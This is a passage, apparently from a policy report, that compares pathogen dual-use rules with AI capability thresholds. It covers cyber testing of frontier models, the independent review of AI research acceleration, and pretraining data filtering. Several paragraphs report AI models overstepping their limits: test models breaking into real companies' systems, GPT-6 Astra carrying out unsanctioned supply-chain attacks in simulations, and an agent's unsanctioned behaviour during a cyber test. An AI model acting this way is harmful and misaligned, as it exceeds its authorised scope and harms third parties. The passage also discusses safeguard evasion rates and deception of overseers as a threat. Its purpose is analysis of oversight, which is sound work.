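They concluded that research on language models counts as dual-use research of concern (DURC), but they did not want to prohibit it. Their recommendations included standard tests for deliberate abuse, attempts by independent testers to provoke harmful behaviour, publication of the results, and rules for dividing responsibility among developers, users and others.

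In biology the seven effects pick out a small number of experiments from a large field, but nearly every capable language model has several of the effects in the AI version, because they describe the technology in general. A reviewer could not use the table to decide which projects to allow and which to stop, as a selective restriction requires. A version limited to a few measurable abilities, such as breaking into computer networks, would be closer to the original.

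Grinbaum and Adomaitis listed other weaknesses themselves. DURC rules work mainly through government grants, but private companies pay for most AI development. Developers can also work abroad or in secret, and cheap methods let small groups build useful models. Grinbaum and Adomaitis therefore feared that any framework would lack "teeth". They also thought the advisory board's advice in biology had been too vague for working scientists, who had to consider scenarios that were "highly unlikely but still credible". They still saw value in the label as a sign that governments took AI seriously. P3CO's reviewers saw only four projects, which suggests that a label isn't enough.

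### Registration and inspection

The Federal Select Agent Program avoids the funding problem because it rests on law, so private laboratories must obey it too. It covers more than 80 dangerous pathogens and toxins. *Catching bugs* (Anderson-Samways and Acharya, 2023), a report for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, proposes the program as a precedent for licensing AI developers.

A laboratory that wants to hold a listed agent must first register with the CDC or the Department of Agriculture. The FBI checks the backgrounds of the people involved, with exemptions for some public institutions. The laboratory must keep an inventory and have plans for security, safety and accidents. Inspectors visit before registration, at each renewal every three years, and at least once in between, often unannounced. Breaking the rules can bring civil or criminal penalties, and the government can order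 a laboratory to stop work immediately.

The programme has used these powers, suspending or revoking ten registrations from 2003 to 2016, when about 300 organisations were registered. It also requires advance approval for a few types of experiment, such as making a listed agent resistant to a useful drug. Between 2014 and 2021, laboratories submitted 113 requests about experiments that might need approval. Officials decided that 20 needed it, and refused eight.

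Those figures differ sharply from P3CO's, but the two systems covered different research, so the totals don't measure which was stricter. The 93 unnecessary requests do show that scientists asked about far more experiments than the rule covered when their laboratory could lose its registration over a mistake. Under P3CO, the funding agency decided what to refer and faced no comparable penalty.

It is harder to show that the programme made anyone safer. Anderson-Samways and Acharya relied partly on interviews with three former CDC officials, who all thought registration was effective, and revoked registrations do not show that accidents were prevented. The 2014 laboratory accidents involved anthrax, smallpox and H5N1, all listed agents, and the CDC was responsible for two of the three. Registration can also burden researchers. One of the former officials described a researcher facing a year's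 wait to register, and in surveys from 2004 and 2005 about 40 percent of researchers said they had paid for security upgrades out of research funds. Studies disagree on whether the rules have held back research on defences.

The programme is weakest on the experiments at issue in the gain-of-function dispute. Its list contains agents already known to be dangerous, so it largely misses new viruses that researchers might create. Canada also keeps a list, but it requires a licence for dangerous work with newly engineered pathogens, based on an assessment of each project. Anderson-Samways and Acharya preferred this combination for AI. They would require a licence before a developer trains a high-risk model, because someone could steal the model before its release, but low-risk work would not need one. They also suggested slowing or pausing development where nobody could assess the risk.

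An AI licence would need an equivalent of the Select Agent Program's list, which is hard to draw up when a developer may not know before training which abilities a model will have. The government would also need inspectors who understand the technology, and it has struggled to hire AI specialists. Anderson-Samways and Acharya acknowledged both problems. Neither rules out a licence, but together they make its scope harder to define than the program's.

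### Is testing for danger a kind of gain-of-function research?

To find out whether a model can help with an attack, testers have to try to get it to help. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) treats this as a necessary part of assessing some hazards, but warns that methods for drawing out more dangerous abilities could be sensitive to share. The same worry about publication started the dispute over the ferret studies.

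Some argue that testing AI models for dangerous abilities is gain-of-function research when testers deliberately bring out such an ability to learn how to defend against it. The model might escape their control, or someone might steal it or copy the method. On this view, the work needs the same outside review as work on an enhanced virus. *Is AI Gain-of-Function research a thing?*, an online forum post, gives an example. Someone who wants to detect whether a model is acquiring the abilities it would need to overpower people may have to build some of those abilities to check that the detector works.

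Escape is a practical concern. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing for hacking ability, with lowered safeguards, had broken into another company's systems (Claims Journal, *OpenAI Models Hacked Another Company’s Systems by Mistake*, 2026). About a week later Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three companies during safety tests. The newsletter *Five Things* (2026) reported Anthropic's disclosure in the same issue as the US ban on dangerous gain-of-function research.

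On the other side, the viruses that spread between ferrets did not exist until laboratories made them, whereas companies build capable AI models for commercial reasons, and a hacking ability that turns up in a test was usually there already. Without the test, the ability would remain unnoticed. Many experiments on how models might deceive their overseers also use weak models that could do little harm if they escaped.

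Whether testing an AI model for dangerous capabilities counts as gain-of-function research depends on what the testers do. Asking a finished model to solve dangerous problems is like studying a natural virus, which the 2014 funding pause generally allowed. Switching off the model's refusals adds no ability, but it makes the existing ability easier to use, so containment matters more. Training the model further on attacks, to see how good it could become, creates something new and is gain-of-function research in the ordinary sense.

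That last kind of test can still meet the standard that Lipsitch and Galvani set for virus experiments. A developer about to release an open-weight model has a good case for running it, because users will be able to train the model further and there may be no safer way to find out what it could then do. The case is weaker if the weights will stay private. Someone other than the testers should judge whether a test meets the standard, because the people who choose such work are probably those who worry about it least.

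### Which lessons survive the differences

The US restricted gain-of-function research mainly by withholding grants, which would not work on privately funded AI companies. The Boston University dispute showed that even in biology, a restriction tied to grants can miss work funded another way. A law like the one behind the Select Agent Program could cover private AI companies, if legislators were willing to pass it.

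The difference between a physical pathogen and a file matters more for some AI abilities than for others. In biology, a person with a model's advice still needs materials, equipment and skill. CSIS describes a study in which non-experts using a leading model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a workable protocol for producing a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. A laboratory trial with 153 participants, using models from mid-2025, found that access to the models had no significant effect on whether participants completed the work. Newer models may help more, but governments can also control the physical steps. A cyberattack has no such steps, so preventing one depends more on restricting the AI's hacking ability.

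Scientists and officials argued for years about what a pathogen experiment could be "reasonably anticipated" to produce. Such predictions are even harder for AI models, because abilities can emerge unexpectedly in training. The growth limit that NIAID placed on EcoHealth's hybrid viruses in 2016 is a better model for AI, because a rule based on measurement can catch a result that nobody foresaw. Capability thresholds for AI models work similarly, but they need an agreed way to measure the result and a firm deadline for reporting it, both of which the EcoHealth condition lacked.

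The conflict of interest is probably worse in AI. NIAID decided whether outsiders would review research that it wanted to fund, but it did not sell the results. An AI company may build a model, test it, judge the test and profit from releasing it. Companies have also begun to judge other people's research. Amodei's September 2026 letter described users who had asked Anthropic's Claude for help with virus experiments, including work on making bird flu spread more easily between mammals. According to Honigsbaum, the virologist Kristian Andersen objected that a company could decide for itself which research was dangerous and "just shut it down". An independent reviewer who could check refusals as well as approvals would help with both Andersen's concern about too much restriction and the P3CO critics' concern about too little.

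Undark found that overbroad limits had held up lower-risk virus studies even before COVID-19. Overbroad limits on AI would also do harm, since the people who lose access may be the ones defending against an attack. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, Hugging Face used AI to reconstruct more than 17,000 logged events in hours instead of days.

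## 2023 to 2026: defining and reviewing dangerous AI capabilities

Since 2023, the leading AI companies have based their restrictions on tests of finished models, whereas pathogen reviewers had to rely on predictions. Anthropic published the first policy of this kind in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed within eight months. In these policies, each company sets its own capability thresholds, and it usually also decides whether its models have reached them.

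### From a harm to a safeguard

A threshold for cyberattacks works roughly like this:

1. The developer describes a harm, such as a model breaking into well-defended company networks without human help.
2. It writes down the level of ability that would make this harm much more likely. That level is the threshold.
3. It chooses tests that stand in for the harm, such as an attack on a simulated network.
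4. It runs the tests and gets scores, such as the share of attempts in which the model took over the network.
5. Its staff judge whether the scores and any other evidence mean that the model has reached the threshold.
6. If the model has reached it, the company must have specified safeguards in place before release, and in some cases before it continues development.

Reviewers have the most discretion when they judge test results, because a score rarely settles whether a model is dangerous. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, describes tests that the company ran with OpenAI on a model released in 2026. GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of 226 hacking challenges built from real systems (38 percent), while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, solved 34 (15 percent). The increase is a clear sign of progress, but someone still has to decide whether a model that fails most of the challenges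 is dangerous.

Tests can also become too easy. A cybersecurity blogger's commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), notes that Anthropic's best task-based tests of AI research ability had "saturated", meaning that strong models scored too high for the tests to show which was stronger. The company then had to rely on less direct evidence, such as how fast its models were improving.

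Capability thresholds lower risk only if the safeguards tied to them work. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests in tests designed to trick it into giving forbidden help with cyberattacks, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. About one request in twelve still succeeded against Astra. Safeguards can also fail unnoticed. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in one of its classifiers, the automated filters that look for dangerous requests, and raised its earlier assessment of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons.

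### Three companies' thresholds

The main developers worry about the same three abilities (biology, cyber and AI research) but define them differently. The table paraphrases OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of September 2025. Anthropic's biology and cyber entries come from the May 2025 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, and its AI-research entry comes from the July 2026 version, as summarised in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) by Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models.

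| Developer | Biology | Cyberattack | AI research |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, "High" | Gives a novice meaningful help in making a known biological or chemical threat | Automates whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or the discovery and use of important security flaws | Helps each OpenAI researcher as much as a very good mid-career engineer would |
| OpenAI, "Critical" | Helps an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or makes a threat without human help | Finds and exploits flaws in many hardened critical systems, or devises and carries out new kinds of attack on hardened targets from a general goal | Fully automates AI research, or makes progress about five times as fast as in 2024 |
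| Google DeepMind | Helps people with low to medium resources enough to add to the expected harm on a severe scale | Helps with high-impact attacks enough to add to the expected harm on a severe scale | Speeds up AI progress substantially compared with historical rates |
| Anthropic | Significantly helps people with a basic technical background make and use a weapon | No formal threshold | Overall progress is, or will be, twice as fast as its best sustained rate before AI contributed much, plausibly because of AI |

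OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), a safety document published with the model in November, still sorts its tests into the same three subjects and two levels.

OpenAI's wording comes closest to being testable, because it mostly describes a task and sometimes the person the model helps. Google's biology and cyber thresholds depend on how much harm the model would add, so the company has to forecast what criminals would do with it. The July 2026 US policy on pathogen research requires a similar forecast, because its test is serious consequences for society. Anthropic's research threshold includes a number, but the company found in 2026 that the rate of AI progress is hard to measure precisely.

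The missing cyber threshold is odd because Anthropic held back Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 over its hacking ability. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz found it strange that the company's August report still left cyberattacks out of its main threat models, though he understood the argument that they are not catastrophic enough on their own. A company can evidently restrict a model without a formal threshold, but outsiders then have no written standard for judging whether it should have acted sooner or not at all.

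The US government once had its own definition. In October 2023 President Joe Biden signed an executive order on AI that covered large general-purpose models that performed very well at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. It gave three examples: making it substantially easier for non-experts to develop or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; enabling powerful cyberattacks by automatically finding and exploiting flaws; and evading human control through deception. A model met the definition even if safeguards kept users from using the dangerous capability.

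Because there were no agreed tests for these abilities, the order temporarily used the amount of computing in training instead. Developers had to report on models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if the data were mainly biological sequences. These thresholds had the same strengths and weaknesses as the list of 15 agents in the 2012 pathogen policy. A company could easily tell whether it was covered, but a dangerous model trained more efficiently could fall below the threshold. The order mainly required companies to report on their models and tests, and did not forbid them to release a model that met the definition. President Donald Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but the companies' own thresholds remained.

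### A network with no planted way in

On 1 December 2026 the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) published *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra*, the most demanding public test of a cyber threshold so far. AISI tested whether these two new OpenAI models and the older GPT-5.6 Sol could find a route through Zero Energy, a simulated company network, and take it over by themselves.

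Earlier simulations by the AI Security Institute (AISI) contained a deliberate weakness for models to find. One was a 32-step attack that AISI estimated would take a human expert 20 hours. No model completed it until April, when Claude Mythos Preview did so in three of ten attempts. Planting a weakness makes a test easier to design, but it also makes it less certain that the result applies to real companies, which don't deliberately make attacks possible. Zero Energy had no planted weakness. According to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026), AISI spent five months designing, building and securing it with the security firm SpecterOps, and the National Cyber Security Centre, the UK's cyber defence agency, reviewed the design.

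| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. An unrelated infrastructure problem stopped GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). Henry de Zoete, AISI's chief executive, wrote that the institute had "expected this range to hold for a lot longer".

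The conditions favoured the models. AISI had switched off their cyber safeguards, so the results do not show what a member of the public could do with the released version. Nobody defended the network during the attacks. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that a setup error gave the models extra access at the start.

Testing without safeguards is the right way to measure an ability, since safeguards can fail and thieves can remove them from a stolen model. The lack of defenders is a bigger limitation, because a security team might have noticed an intruder during the 15 hours of a typical run, and the test can't measure how often. The setup error makes it harder to say how well the hardened design would have held up. If GPT-5.6 Sol had the same extra access, the error was not enough by itself to let a model in, since Sol failed in every run.

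Twelve successes in twelve attempts are also compatible with a true success rate as low as about 78 percent, by the kind of statistical rule Lipsitch and Inglesby applied to laboratory accidents. Even that rate would be alarming. The success rate on other networks is more uncertain, and more runs on this one would not reduce that uncertainty.

AISI said the results supported OpenAI's view that both Astra models had reached its "Critical" level for cyberattack. The results match the second half of OpenAI's definition, which covers new kinds of attack on hardened targets by a model given a general goal. Zero Energy followed many recommended defensive practices, and no human helped the models. AISI also reported that, besides reusing known tools, the models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired tools of their own, which it had not seen in its simulations before.

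This is good evidence for the rating, though a simulation without defenders only approximates a hardened target. The first half of the definition, about flaws in many critical systems, would need other tests. AISI had early access to GPT-6.2 Astra and tested it between 10 and 13 November. OpenAI itself rated the model at launch the following week. AISI published its report two weeks after that, confirming a classification that OpenAI had already acted on.

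### Anthropic's factor of two

The AI-research threshold covers a less direct danger than a weapon or a break-in. If AI systems do much of the work of building their successors, dangerous abilities could arrive faster than people can prepare safeguards. Anthropic's July 2026 policy sets two conditions for this threshold. The company must "observe or expect" progress at twice the earlier rate, and the cause must plausibly be AI doing AI research, rather than more computing power or other inputs.

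Evidence of a speed-up had been accumulating for months. Anthropic reported that in the second quarter of 2026 its staff merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021 to 2024. In a July note, METR (2026) estimated how this might affect a researcher's total output. If coding used to take half of a researcher's time, output rises under one standard economic model by a factor of the square root of eight, or about 2.8. All the models in the note gave a factor of more than two.

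The calculation assumes that a line of code is worth as much as it was before 2025, which is doubtful if AI writes longer programs for the same job. Doubling a researcher's output would not necessarily double how fast models improve either, because progress also depends on computing power. The note was therefore a reason to examine the threshold more closely, but it did not show that Anthropic had crossed it.

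In its public risk report in August, Anthropic wrote that AI was making its research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compared this with the private version, which METR was allowed to read. Anthropic's central estimate in that version was just under 2. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

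METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that the catastrophic risk from its mid-July models was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the early warning threshold.

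The public sentence was consistent with the central estimate but still misleading, because a measurement this uncertain cannot distinguish 1.97 from 2, and readers of the public version could not see how close to 2 the company thought it was. EcoHealth's dispute with NIH over the tenfold growth limit was similar. When a rule depends on a number, the organisation it binds has a reason to prefer a way of measuring that keeps it below that number.

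#### What METR measured

METR then made its own estimate. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of roughly 2.5 full-time staff inside Anthropic between 12 August and 29 October. They held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

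The main measurement used Anthropic's version of an index that combines many tests into one score. Since October 2025 the score had grown 1.9 times as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9.

METR judged the acceleration to be a factor of about two on well-specified tasks, but would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3. The estimate fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. Either the index had understated how good Anthropic's earlier models were, in which case part of Anthropic's apparent acceleration was not real, or other companies' models were better tuned to the tests.

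METR also guessed that AI caused about 80 percent of the current acceleration. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the acceleration. But much of the evidence came from tasks with clear right answers, and progress on more open-ended work may be slower.

METR's baseline differs slightly from the one in Anthropic's policy, which refers to the best rate before AI contributed much to research. If AI was already helping by 2025, METR's comparison understates the acceleration. Cotra, who did not work on METR's assessment or see the redacted parts, concluded from the report and the policy that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold.

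#### The filing of 10 November

Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public and disclosed its position in documents for investors. In early November it wrote that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November, five days after METR's report, it said it had met the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports the company's explanation that it had based this on its "overall rate of progress" and on the abilities it expected later models to have, not on observations of the models it already had.

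One day earlier, Anthropic had said in a safety document for Claude Mythos 5.2 that it did not think the model had met the threshold, though it called this assessment uncertain. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because one is about a single model and the other is about the direction of the company's research.

A threshold based on expectation can give people more time to prepare, which is its purpose. But it has the same problem as the phrase "reasonably anticipated" in the funding pause, because informed people can disagree about what a model that does not exist yet will be able to do. Outsiders can repeat a test on a released model, but to check Anthropic's expectation they would need to see its unreleased models and research plans.

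### Who can check the developer

Outside evaluators of AI can examine only what developers give them, just as P3CO's reviewers could examine only what others passed on to them. Developers have been giving evaluators deeper access. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot study of what might go wrong with AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, all of which took part. By the autumn, METR's staff were spending eleven weeks at a single developer, Anthropic, but they did not have unrestricted access to its internal systems or unreleased models.

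In the pilot study, METR said that the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions, except where it noted otherwise. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), by contrast, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The report explains that the company had the right to remove any non-public information. METR could still publish its main conclusions freely, and could disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them.

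Anthropic said the redactions were meant to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". This is a serious reason, because publishing a faster way to build AI could spread the danger that the threshold is meant to detect. The redactions also protect Anthropic's lead over its competitors, and outsiders cannot tell how much each motive counted. METR added that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so the public cannot check the part of the assessment where a second opinion would help most.

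The arrangement was still much better than P3CO's, under which HHS withheld the reviewers' names and their reasoning. METR listed the kinds of evidence it could and could not discuss, and it published its disagreement with the company. It had also done so in May, when it found that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research (METR, 2026). METR criticised a staff survey for its small sample and the framing of its questions, and said Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before automating all of it.

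Evaluators also have limited time and staff. METR's work at Anthropic took about half a year of one person's time and covered one ability. The AI Security Institute had studied more than 30 advanced systems in roughly its first two years, but GPT-6.2 Astra took a few days to beat a test that the institute had spent five months building. Dangerous tests also need secure facilities. In autumn 2026, the institute described security changes it had made to its own evaluations and published an incident report on an AI agent's unsanctioned behaviour during a cyber test.

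A developer's own results are not enough, as two sets of tests on GPT-6 Astra show. OpenAI reported that the model was better than GPT-5.6 Sol at respecting security boundaries and staying within its authorised scope. In September, AISI found that in simulations GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models had. Such attacks reach a target through software or suppliers it relies on. OpenAI and AISI ran different tests, so both findings may be correct, but a reader who had seen only OpenAI's would have had a more reassuring picture of the model.

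Neither METR nor AISI can overrule a developer. METR thought it plausible that Anthropic's July models had crossed the threshold, but Anthropic did not declare the threshold met until November. AISI's support for the "Critical" rating was useful to OpenAI. If AISI had disagreed with a lower rating, it could have published its objection but could not have stopped the release. Members of the US Congress have proposed a regulator with the power to stop a release.

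AI companies therefore have more control over classifying their own work than biologists did. Under the 2014 dual-use rules, a scientist made the first assessment, but the university's review body could reverse it. An AI company writes the threshold, chooses most of the tests and makes the final decision. The practical argument for this is that developers know their models best, can test them during training before anyone else has seen them, and can decide faster than an outside body. It is much like the argument for letting virologists classify their own experiments.

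These are good reasons to let a developer make the first assessment, but not the final one. The two cases in late 2026 count against the suspicion that companies will always deny that a model is dangerous. OpenAI gave its models its highest cyber rating, and Anthropic eventually said it had met its research threshold. But a company may have reasons to announce a dangerous ability, since doing so also shows customers and investors how capable its models are.

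### The same skill for attack and defence

Even an independent reviewer would find it hard to separate a harmful ability from a useful one. Companies pay security firms to attack their networks and report what needs fixing, and a model that can break into Zero Energy could do that job for $168. Irregular measures how well models discover flaws, exploit them and combine several steps into an attack. Defenders need to discover flaws as much as attackers do, and they often need to exploit a flaw to prove that it is real.

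The biology thresholds are meant to avoid this problem by specifying who receives the help. OpenAI's "High" level concerns novices, because a trained virologist already has much of the knowledge a novice lacks. Its "Critical" level includes helping experts, but only with new and highly dangerous threats. Anthropic's August report similarly assessed known chemical and biological weapons as a separate category. These distinctions are useful for measuring risk, but less useful when a model has to answer a question, because a student, a vaccine researcher and an attacker may all ask why the same experiment failed.

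OpenAI varies its restrictions by user. For accounts it considers higher risk, the model refuses a wider range of dual-use requests, and the company monitors more of the user's activity. This spares most users the strictest limits, but it requires the company to classify people as well as models. A security researcher whose ordinary work looks like an attack could be wrongly classified as higher risk.

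Refusal tests can fail to measure how much a restriction hinders defenders. The 91.5 percent figure is how often GPT-6 Astra refused requests that OpenAI had already decided to forbid. To show the effect on defenders, OpenAI would also have to publish how often the model refuses legitimate security work and how long wrongly flagged users wait to regain access.

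## 2025 to 2026: keeping a capability out of a model

Refusals and user checks are meant to control who can use a dangerous ability, but they leave it in the model. With data filtering, the developer tries to stop the model from acquiring the ability at all. If this works, the model can't answer an attacker's question, so nobody has to distinguish attackers from students. The main drawback is that the model can't answer the students' questions either.

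### Training a model without a subject

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested filtering on language models with 6.9 billion parameters, more than three times the size of those in other open studies at the time. They worked in five steps:

1. They chose a subject, biology that could help someone make a weapon. To avoid testing for real weapons knowledge, they used harmless questions on closely related topics.
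2. They classified the documents. A program searched each one for a list of technical terms, and about 92 percent contained too few to need a second look. A small AI classifier, trained partly on examples that experts had labelled, could then examine the rest.
3. They removed documents. Their stronger filter skipped the classifier and dropped every document with two or more listed terms, which was 8.42 percent of the main training data. The weaker filter used the classifier in the final stage of training, where it removed about 5 percent of documents instead of 9.
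4. They trained new models on the remaining text, and one on unfiltered text for comparison. All the models processed the same amount of text, so a lower score could not be due to less training.
5. They tested the models on the target subject, school and college biology, 53 subjects outside biology, and common-sense reasoning.

The classifier used less than 1 percent as much computing as training did. The filtered models scored much lower on the target subject, and no better than chance when they had to rate each possible answer separately. Their scores outside biology did not measurably fall.

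The team first had to fix the test, because always choosing the longest answer scored 46 percent on the original four-option questions. They discarded the questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also tried training models on false statements about dangerous biology, hoping to confuse them further. This didn't reliably help, and it often raised the filtered models' scores.

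### Filtering, unlearning and refusals

Training a finished model to refuse requests leaves the knowledge in place, while unlearning is further training that tries to erase or scramble it. Filtering the training data comes before either, so the developer does not have to find and remove knowledge already spread through billions of parameters.

When O'Brien and colleagues questioned models directly, they found little difference between filtering and circuit breaking, a method that disrupts a finished model's processing of harmful material. Further training can restore some of the knowledge that filtering keeps out, but filtering resisted this more than ten times as well as the methods they applied after the initial training. This resistance matters most for open-weight models.

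Filtering has a disadvantage: a developer has to choose what to filter before knowing what the model will be able to do, whereas refusals can be adjusted after seeing how it behaves. Correcting a filtering mistake properly may also mean training the model again, which is expensive.

### A third less, or three points less

Anthropic published its own experiment in the same month, with a smaller effect. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) trained pairs of models with and without pretraining data on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The unfiltered model answered 33.7 percent of the weapons-related questions correctly, and the filtered one 30.8 percent. Guessing would score 25 percent, so filtering cut the margin over guessing by a third, from 8.7 points to 5.8.

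Anthropic's headline figure was this 33 percent reduction. The figure is correct, but the drop was only 2.9 points, and the unfiltered model had little of this knowledge to begin with. The experiment is better evidence that filtering can preserve other abilities, since scores for prose, computer code and general knowledge did not drop significantly. When the filter was too aggressive, performance in chemistry and biology declined first.

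The team also found that a classifier's test score is a poor guide to how well it filters. Of the six methods the team tried, the most accurate was giving a large Claude model written instructions on what to flag. This was too expensive to run on all the data, so the team used it only to check documents that a smaller classifier had already flagged. Models trained on data filtered with both checks scored slightly higher on the weapons questions than models trained on unfiltered data. One possible reason is that the team had measured accuracy on documents written by AI, which may differ from real web pages. Training a model on the filtered data may be the only reliable way to find out whether a filter works.

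### Larger models lose more

The 2025 experiments used models far smaller than the leading ones, which left open whether filtering would still work as models grew. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026), Rathi and Radford trained models of 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. Models this small have too little knowledge of weapons for a useful test, so the researchers tried to remove knowledge of medicine while keeping knowledge of biology.

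They also compared two ways of removing text. One discarded whole documents, as the earlier experiments had. The other hid individual tokens (words or parts of words), so a news story could lose its sentence about a disease and keep the rest. Hiding tokens removed as much medical knowledge as discarding documents did, with less damage to the model's knowledge of biology.

Token filtering and document filtering both worked better in larger models. After token filtering, the largest model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about one seven-thousandth of the computing power. With document filtering, the fraction was about one-thirtieth. The filtered models scored close to chance on two medical exams. They did slightly worse than unfiltered models in biology and no worse in other sciences.

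Token filtering made refusals easier to teach, even though a model has to recognise a subject in order to decline it. After the same refusal training, models trained with medical tokens filtered out refused medical questions twice as often as unfiltered models, and did not refuse noticeably more ordinary requests. Models trained with whole documents filtered out refused ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones. A developer who filters whole documents could therefore end up with a model that is less useful on subjects the filter never targeted.

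The trend with size may not continue, because larger models learn more from each example, so a few dangerous documents that a classifier misses could matter more. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, tried to remove Spanish from a model trained on children's stories in English and Spanish, and found that filtering quickly lost its effect when even a little Spanish remained. The experiments on size show that filtering gets stronger as models grow if the classifier is good, but not how good it must be for a model like Kimi K3.1 Pro, which has about 400 times as many parameters as the models O'Brien and colleagues trained.

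### Models that have never seen a virus

Researchers use models trained on protein or DNA sequences to predict what a mutation will do or to design new proteins, and many of these models are open-weight. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) cites an assessment of 57 leading biological AI tools, in which 61.5 percent of those classed as potentially dangerous were fully open-source.

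Filtering the training data is the usual safeguard for biological AI models. Evo 2's developers trained it on DNA but left out the genomes of viruses that infect animals, plants and other organisms whose cells have nuclei. ESM3-open's developers left a large set of viral proteins out of the data for their protein model. This made the model much worse at predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins, but hardly any worse for other proteins.

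A filter for viral sequences is easier to define than one for dangerous text, because public databases already record which organism a sequence comes from. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026), Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues used those labels to train protein models of 8 million to 3 billion parameters with and without viral data. They then scored how well each model ranked mutations by their effect, with 1 being a perfect ranking.

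| Improvement from the smallest to the largest model | No filter | All viral proteins removed |
|---|---|---|
| Viral proteins | 0.196 | 0.071 |
| Other proteins | 0.232 | 0.231 |

With greater size, the filtered models improved almost as much as unfiltered ones on other proteins, but only about a third as much on viral ones. This is close to what a selective restriction is supposed to do. As with the language models, filtering had a greater effect on larger models. Maiwald and colleagues note that Roland and colleagues also reported this trend in 2026 for language models of up to 5 billion parameters.

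The effect of filtering varied widely between virus families, which the averages don't show. Most of the loss in performance came from retroviruses, the family that includes HIV. The models lost almost nothing on the family that includes influenza, which has been at the centre of the gain-of-function dispute since 2011. Filtering tended to reduce performance most where the unfiltered models were good, and they were best at retroviruses. They may have had little skill with influenza to remove. The tests also measured skill with viral proteins in general, and nobody has yet established how that relates to the ability to cause harm.

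Maiwald and colleagues also compared broad filters with narrow ones, a choice officials had faced in writing the pathogen rules. The narrow filter removed only proteins from viruses that infect humans, which made up 0.11 percent of the data. The broad filter removed all viral proteins and their close relatives, or 4.8 percent. It removed about 42 times as much data, but in a 650-million-parameter model it reduced performance on viral proteins only 1.6 times as much. A developer could therefore get most of the effect while keeping proteins from viruses that infect bacteria or plants.

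The narrower filters mostly affected models' skill with the virus families those filters removed from the data. Models did not pick up the missing skill from data on other viruses, which supports the proposal in *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* to control access to the most sensitive data.

### Kimi K3.1 Pro

In October 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI applied filtering to Kimi K3.1 Pro, a leading open-weight model. During development, the company had noticed the model getting steadily better at finding and exploiting software flaws. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) reports that Moonshot traced this ability to security material mixed into general training data and to security exercises used in the last stage of training. The company removed both from the version it planned to release and kept the ordinary programming tasks.

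Moonshot then ran its own test of the ability to exploit recently disclosed flaws in real software, such as the Linux kernel. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) gives the results.

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |

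Filtering the security material out of K3.1 Pro's training data did weaken the model on these tasks. Two versions, trained with and without the material, took the same test, and the released, filtered version failed 19 percent of the tasks, twice as many as the other. Each model had three attempts at a task, so the scores may understate how much less reliable a single attempt became. The released version also did not beat DeepSeek's model, which the unfiltered version would have done.

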